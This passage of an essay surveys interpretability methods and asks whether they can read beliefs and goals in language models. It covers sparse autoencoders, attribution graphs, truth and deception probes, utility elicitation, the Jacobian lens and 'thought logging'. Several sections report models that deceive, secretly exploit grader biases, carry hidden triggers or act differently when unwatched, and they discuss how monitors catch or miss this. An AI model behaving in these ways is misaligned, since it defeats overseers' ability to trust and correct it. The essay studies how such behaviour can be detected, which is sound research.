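The sparsity penalty can also distort the latents. Suppose a model uses the direction (1, 0) for animals and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a cat, so a text about a cat gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent for each direction needs an activation of 1 from both, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A latent that points along (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activation of 1.41, at a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore incurs a lower penalty if its "animal" latent fires for dogs and horses but not for cats. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

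An engineer who looked only at the strongest activations would label the first latent "animals" and miss the exception. The model's vector for cats still extends 1 unit along the direction for animals, so the gap is in the autoencoder, which isn't part of the model. If she noticed the exception but not its source, she might conclude that the model doesn't represent cats as animals. She can check for this by measuring the model's activation along the latent's direction, as well as checking whether the latent fires.

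Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different latents if they start from different random weights. This is a problem for the view that latents are identical to the model's vehicles, since what a model represents can't depend on the starting weights of a separate network trained afterwards.

A defender can reply that each autoencoder finds some of the model's directions and misses others. If so, latents that turn up in several runs are better candidates for vehicles, although those found only once may still be real. But two autoencoders may also divide the same activations in incompatible ways. One might treat the vector (1, 1) as the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another treats it as a single part. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so to choose between them we have to find out which parts the model's later layers respond to separately.

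### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs address this question by tracing how latents affect one another inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a set of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They used a relative of the autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input, which lets a researcher follow the computation from one layer to the next. Each node in the graph is an active latent, and each arrow's weight measures how much one latent directly contributes to another. For example, if a latent has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the next latent's input, the arrow has a weight of 1.5.

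In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Latents for Dallas contribute to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Ordinary steering shows only a latent's effect on the output, but these graphs also show its effects on other latents. They are therefore the closest thing interpretability has to the inferences that conceptual role semantics appeals to. The Texas latents have the role we would expect of a state that represents Texas, because the mention of a Texan city activates them and they lead to different conclusions depending on which other latents are active. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts this view, holding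 that latents get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in, from the words of the prompt to the probabilities of the next word. This is a short-armed theory, so it can't determine whether "Texas" refers to the US state or only to a pattern in text.

The arrows in a graph show which latents affect which, but researchers still label most latents by the texts that activate them. A graph can therefore be right about the effects and wrong about what any of the latents represent. It also describes a simplified copy of the model, in which latents stand in for the original components. A swap like the one from Texas to California is important because it tests the graph's prediction on the model itself.

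Graphs of this kind also leave a lot out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a related method on a model with 26 layers and about 426,000 latents. It scores only the latents that differ between a normal prompt and a corrupted one, which still leaves 10,700 to 31,100 per example. Researchers have to discard most of these to get a readable graph.

### Scoring the autoencoder and its labels

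An autoencoder and the procedure that labels its latents need separate marks, because nobody compares the latents with any property until the labelling begins.

| | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Labels from activating inputs | Directly, if tested on new texts | Not at all | Not at all |
| Labels from steering | Not at all | Indirectly | Not at all |
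| Attribution graphs with interventions | Indirectly | Indirectly | Not at all |

Input-based labels score higher on information because a single latent is about as simple as a probe can be, and the test measures how well the latent's activity matches the label. The score would be lower if the model under study were the only judge of whether a text fits the label, as with Claude 3 Sonnet.

Most steering studies don't check whether other properties stay the same, so they test use only indirectly. The experiments that transferred Tokyo's country to Paris did check, and they come close to a direct test. But autoencoders restricted to nearly random directions passed about as often, so success on this test may be due more to the search for the right set of latents than to what any one latent represents. Listing the words that a latent's direction would promote doesn't change any activations, so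 by itself it doesn't test use.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

Few studies examine latents on inputs that the model gets wrong. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues did so in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), using two Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The latents partly predicted whether an answer would be wrong. Many of the predictive latents also depended on irrelevant details, such as the prompt's wording or which letter marked the right answer, so the researchers filtered these out. When they adapted an earlier method for finding latents behind false answers, 95.5% of the latents it relied on failed the same filter.

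They then changed the remaining latents one at a time. This shifted the model's preference between answers more than changing randomly chosen latents did, and it corrected more wrong answers, but corrections were still rare. The same change could also push the model towards the right answer in one version of a question and away from it in another that differed only in format or answer order. They conclude that these latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context and aren't the mechanism behind the mistakes.

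A latent that is more active when the model is wrong may not be misrepresenting anything, because it might accurately indicate that the question is hard. To find a misrepresentation, a researcher needs a latent with a specific content that is false of the input, such as a latent that has been well tested as representing cats but fires for a fox. She could then set the latent to zero, as a version of Harding's *correct* intervention. She would also have to measure the network's own activation along the latent's direction, in case the autoencoder introduced the error.

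## From represented features to beliefs and goals

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent that represents killing and another that represents humans, and both are active. Chalmers points out that the model might be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. The list of active concepts would be the same in both cases. Even if we knew the whole proposition, the model could take several attitudes to it. It might believe that someone has killed humans, want this to happen, or merely suppose it, as it would if a user asked about the plot of a thriller.

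We explain what people do by citing propositional attitudes such as belief, desire and supposition. Someone who believes that a war has started may stock up on food, whereas someone who wants a war may help to start one. Most latents' labels name only a concept, not an attitude. The Othello-GPT results come close to showing an attitude, because the model chooses moves as if the board it represents were the real one, which is roughly what it would do if it believed that representation.

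### Thought logs

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system uses the facts about an AI system's computation to list the AI system's attitudes over time. In his example, the log for a chess player contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 (80% confidence) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He would also like logs to show which attitudes were reasons for others, and which mechanisms produced them.

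No log could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Napoleon was Swedish, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time and would be encoded in a network's activations. The log would leave out dispositional attitudes, which a network stores in its weights.

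Because many people deny that AI systems have minds, he also introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. These attitudes can also have contents that don't resemble sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. Using the broader category avoids a long dispute about minds, but it makes each entry in the log less informative, because "goal" can describe both a thermostat and a person who wants a warm room. If someone unplugs the heater, the person will look for the plug and the thermostat won't, and a safety team reading the log needs to know which behavior to expect.

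Chalmers looks for a model's attitudes in its activations because the reasoning it writes before answering is an unreliable log of them. He cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that these chains of thought often contain false claims about why a model gave its answer. The chains probably also omit a great deal.

### Binding concepts into propositions

A log has to record which concepts go together. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The same four concepts would be active if Greg and Laura swapped jobs, so a list of active concepts would not show who has which job.

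Their method first uses separate probes to find the names and the occupations. It then compares the activations at those words within a binding subspace, a small set of directions in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist". Suppose this subspace has two dimensions, with Greg at (0.9, 0.1), "nurse" at (1, 0) and "physicist" at (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0.9 for Greg and "nurse" but 0.1 for Greg and "physicist", so the method outputs *WorksAs(Greg, nurse)*. With 20 names and 20 occupations, there are 400 such propositions. The method needs only one probe for names, one for occupations and one comparison rule, rather than a separate probe for each proposition.

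The probes that Feng and colleagues trained on simple templates also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The decoded propositions stayed true to the text in three situations where the models' answers did not: when the prompt contained malicious instructions, when someone had trained a hidden trigger into the model, and when the model relied on gender stereotypes. This is good evidence that the probes don't merely detect what the model is about to say.

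It is less clear what the binding directions represent. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small subspace that mainly encodes order and that causally determines which items a model binds together. Greg and "nurse" may therefore share a value in this subspace because each came first in its category. Under an information-based theory, that value represents a position in the text, while under a use-based theory it represents that Greg and the job belong together. A text such as "Greg and Laura work together. The physicist is Laura and the nurse is Greg" could separate order from pairing, because Greg is the first name but his job is the second job. The subspace's position may also vary between contexts, according to *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), although the mappings from one context to another have a consistent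 structure.

A log that bound "kill" to "humans" would still leave out the "don't", so it must also record negation. Negation has caused trouble for attempts to find out what models believe.

### Truth probes

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find out which statements a model takes to be true without telling the probe any right answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to give the pair probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that minimize

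$$L = \bigl[p_+ - (1 - p_-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2 .$$

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes them away from 0.5. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.10, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

A probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. If a prompt says that Alice thinks the answer is "yes", a probe that gives 1 to whatever Alice thinks and 0 to its opposite has zero loss. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that probes for arbitrary properties can minimize the loss in this way, and some of the probes they trained did detect a character's opinion.

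Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements instead, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction. Truth probes trained on one topic, such as comparisons of numbers, often worked on another, such as Spanish translations. When they moved activations along the direction, Llama 2 models began to classify false statements as true. This is much better evidence than probe accuracy alone, because it shows that the direction affects the model's classifications.

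Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested Burns's method and a supervised one by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They found that the probes failed to generalize in very basic ways, such as from ordinary statements to the same statements with "not" added. To see how this can happen, suppose the first entry of an activation vector is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is the same except that its sign flips whenever the statement contains "not". The entries always agree on statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those can learn to use either. If it uses the second, it will get every negated statement wrong. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions much like these entries in several models, which suggests that some earlier probes failed because they mixed the two.

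Even a probe that handles negation might track what most people believe, since in most test questions the common belief is also the true one. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless reject the argument that models can't have beliefs because they only predict text. They argue that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

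### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a representation must meet four standards to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it should be right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity:** it should work the same way across topics.
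- **Use:** the model should rely on it when deciding what to output.

Accuracy has to be limited in this way because people and models have false beliefs. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should classify that statement as true. Training the probe on correct labels pushes it towards classifying the statement as false. A researcher can check for this by testing the probe on questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

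Coherence comes in degrees. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "there is a cat" and 0.4 to "there is no cat", the two don't add up to 1 as they should, but people's credences often don't either. A model can use a belief without stating it. For example, a model trying to mislead a tourist must use its belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to avoid saying so. In that model, raising the activation for "true" might make "Paris" less likely, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a failed intervention.

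Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a related requirement: a model might need to tag sentences as true or false and use those tags to determine its output. They report that researchers disagree about whether models do this, and that Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

Later results don't settle the matter. Stefan Schouten and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth probes respond to relevant earlier sentences in the prompt, as they should, but often respond to irrelevant ones too, which counts against strict coherence. Changing the model's representations of the premises along the probes' directions also affected how the probes classified conclusions that followed from them. The directions therefore seem to play some part in inference, which supports use.

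Also in 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect deception and tested them on a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. Their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, using a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. Deception involves a gap between what a system believes and what it says, but a probe can detect that something is wrong without revealing what the system believes. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a monitor with these rates would also raise about 100 false alarms for each deception it caught.

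### Why goals are harder

Information-based theories are of little help with goals. A chess player can want to win on move 3, when she hasn't won and may never win. An internal state that correlates well with later wins is more likely to be a prediction of winning than a desire to win. A state could also correlate with instructions, such as a prompt to win, but a system can understand an instruction without adopting it. Chalmers notes a related problem, which is that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals because researchers would need independent information about the system's goals to train the probe.

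Use-based theories are more promising. According to the belief-desire-action principle, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. A chess player who gives up her queen may want to win and believe that the sacrifice leads to checkmate, or she may want to let a child win and believe that it doesn't. We can't tell which she wants from this one move unless we know what she believes. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, calls belief and desire "correlative" states.

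Decision theory has a more exact version. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, we can assign each outcome $o$ a number $u(o)$, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility

$$EU = \sum_o p(o)\, u(o) .$$

One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers cats to dogs and dogs to foxes must also prefer cats to foxes. The gambles also measure how strong the preferences are. We can set the utility of a cat at 1 and a fox at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a dog and a gamble with a 70% chance of a cat and a 30% chance of a fox, a dog's utility is 0.7. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

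That theorem takes the probabilities as given. Other theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, derive both credences and utilities from choices, but need further assumptions to get a unique answer. Suppose an agent gives rain a credence of 0.25 and values a prize at 4 whatever the weather. Winning the prize in rain adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to a bet's expected utility, and winning it in dry weather adds 0.75 × 4 = 3. An agent with a credence of 0.5 who values the prize at 2 in rain and 6 in dry weather gets the same two numbers. If we rescale the values of all other prizes in the same way, the two agents will make identical choices. Savage's theorem selects one description by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather.

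### Utility Engineering

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied this approach to language models in "Utility Engineering". They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model treats utilities as noisy, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so the probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

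where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cycles in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities they gave to gambles were closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. Linear probes could predict these utilities fairly well from the larger models' activations. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries far more than in others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models acquire value systems as they get larger.

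Critics doubt that the answers reveal anything so stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that preferences measured by surveys can change considerably with how the questions are presented, and that narrow experiments can give a misleading picture of a model's values. A forced choice, for example, has no option for rating two lives as equally valuable. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, presenting each pair in both orders will result in each option being chosen 50% of the time, which the statistical analysis treats as indifference. That may be a reasonable interpretation, but the choices might equally have nothing to do with the content of the question.

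The consistency Mazeika and colleagues found is hard to explain as noise, but a model could also answer consistently because it has learned what a certain kind of person would say, as a novelist can answer for a character. To support the claim about goals, the utilities should also predict what a model does when its actions have consequences and nobody asks about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues did test whether models' answers to open-ended questions agreed with the utilities, and agreement increased with scale, but these were still answers to questions. The probes don't provide the missing evidence, because their labels came from the same forced choices. A researcher could change the represented utility that a probe decodes and see whether an agent then pursues a different outcome.

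### Dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They consider it an open question whether models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

One reason to doubt that language models have beliefs and desires is that a model that only produces text seems to have few actions available. One reply is that some models control robot arms, and that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents are a stronger example. They break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when it fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the task.

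Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce only a loose collection of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The point about users seems weak, since an employee can want to finish a job her manager chose. The lack of memory limits how long an agent's beliefs last, but someone with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea.

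They regard instability as the most serious threat. A slight change in wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as a range of means to one end. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, one wanting to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it is lying to some of them. The second reply needs a constraint, because nearly any output would please some possible user. We can test it if we can independently read the model's beliefs about the current user and use them to predict what it will say.

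Representationalist views define beliefs and desires as internal states with the right roles. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier to argue that a model has beliefs and desires on these views than on interpretivist ones, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Interpretivist views depend entirely on the model's behaviour, which is unstable.

### What a model can report

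If a log could draw on states that a model is able to put into words, it might avoid some of the labelling problem. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

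the average effect that a small change to an activation at position $t$ has on the final layer at that position or a later one, $t'$. Combining this with the weights that score each word gives one direction per token. An activation lies along the direction for "spider" if, averaged over many contexts, it makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. They call the activations that a few such directions can make up the J-space.

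The lens defines contents by their use in producing words, but the interventions suggest that it finds more than tendencies to say things. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer to "6". On 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

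The J-space holds a small part of what a model represents. When the activations for a concept are split into a J-space part and a remainder, the J-space part accounts for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely reports in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

Other behaviour relies on information outside the J-space. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The swapped state has much of the role of a belief that the passage is in French, but the model's behaviour as a whole fits neither that belief nor the belief that the passage is in Spanish. A log of the J-space would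 contain the beliefs the model can report and reason with, but not the information it uses to continue the text.

The lens outputs words, but doesn't show what attitude the model has toward the things they represent. When one model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the lens showed "orange" along with "thinking" and "imagine". The last two words suggest an attitude, but nothing in the list connects them to the orange. Concepts also sometimes appeared when the model was told to ignore them. In another test, the researchers used a model that others had trained to believe that the systems grading its answers had certain biases, and to secretly exploit those biases. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a comparison model. Such words could be very useful for detecting that something is wrong,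 but they fit both the belief that the graders are biased and the goal of exploiting their biases.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can't show how concepts fit together. A monitor needs to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", so Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this limitation in *A Bag of Concepts?* on three open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They trained probes to tell who did something to whom in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The probes were 97.5–98.9% accurate when given the full activations at the end of the sentence, but only 57.3–58.7% accurate when given the J-space. Chance is 50%, and random subspaces of the same size did slightly better than the J-space.

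When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probes on a pair of people absent from the training data, accuracy from the full activations fell to 28%, below chance. They attribute this to the probing setup, but it means the high scores aren't evidence of a general representation of who acts on whom. Although a probe can hardly read the roles in the J-space, one Gemma model seems to need something there to keep track of them. Removing the most active J-space directions at the person's name lowered that model's accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no such effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding.

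### Whether there is one log to recover

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a more basic objection to thought logging. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organization. On interpretivist views, the system would then have no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and a log's contents would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

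The two agents who bet on rain show how this could happen. One log would record a credence of 0.25 and the other a credence of 0.5, with different utilities, and no choice the system made would favour either. (The problem is related to the one about plus and quus, but here it affects two attitudes at once.)

One reply is that some differences between logs are like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, a comparison Donald Davidson made. If we can translate one log into the other without loss, they may describe the same facts. This reply works for the units of utility but is less convincing for the bets on rain, because we ordinarily think that an agent who finds rain as likely as not disagrees with one who thinks it unlikely.

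A better reply is to look inside the network. Suppose it computes each of the two contributions, 1 and 3, by multiplying a pair of numbers. If one number in each pair changes with the weather forecast but stays the same whatever the prize, we have good reason to call it a credence and the other a utility. We can then read off whether the credence is 0.25 or 0.5. Interpretivists can accept this reply, since Lewis's version of the view already allows facts about a system's internals. But if a network computes each contribution in one step, without separate numbers for credence and utility, as it might, we can't decide between the logs by looking inside.

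Rationality constraints could narrow the choice further. Chalmers thinks that some version of the belief-desire-action principle is probably part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, so any acceptable log would have to respect it. Both logs about rain do, so we can't use that principle alone to choose between them. We could add that credences should match the frequencies in the evidence, which would favour 0.25 if it had rained on a quarter of similar days. But then we could never find that the system's credences were badly wrong. Chalmers also warns that principles drawn from human psychology may mislead us about AI.

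A log could instead record only what all the acceptable interpretations have in common. For the bets on rain, it would leave out the agent's credence and record that the agent would rather win a prize if it stays dry than win the same prize if it rains. Readers could predict the agent's bets from this record, but they couldn't tell whether the agent needs a better forecast.

Many disagreements that matter for safety are ordinary empirical ones. For example, the goal of being honest and the goal of appearing honest while someone is checking may both fit everything a system has done under supervision. But the two goals would lead to different behaviour when the system believes nobody is checking, so a team can test which one it has if they can tell whether it believes it is being watched.
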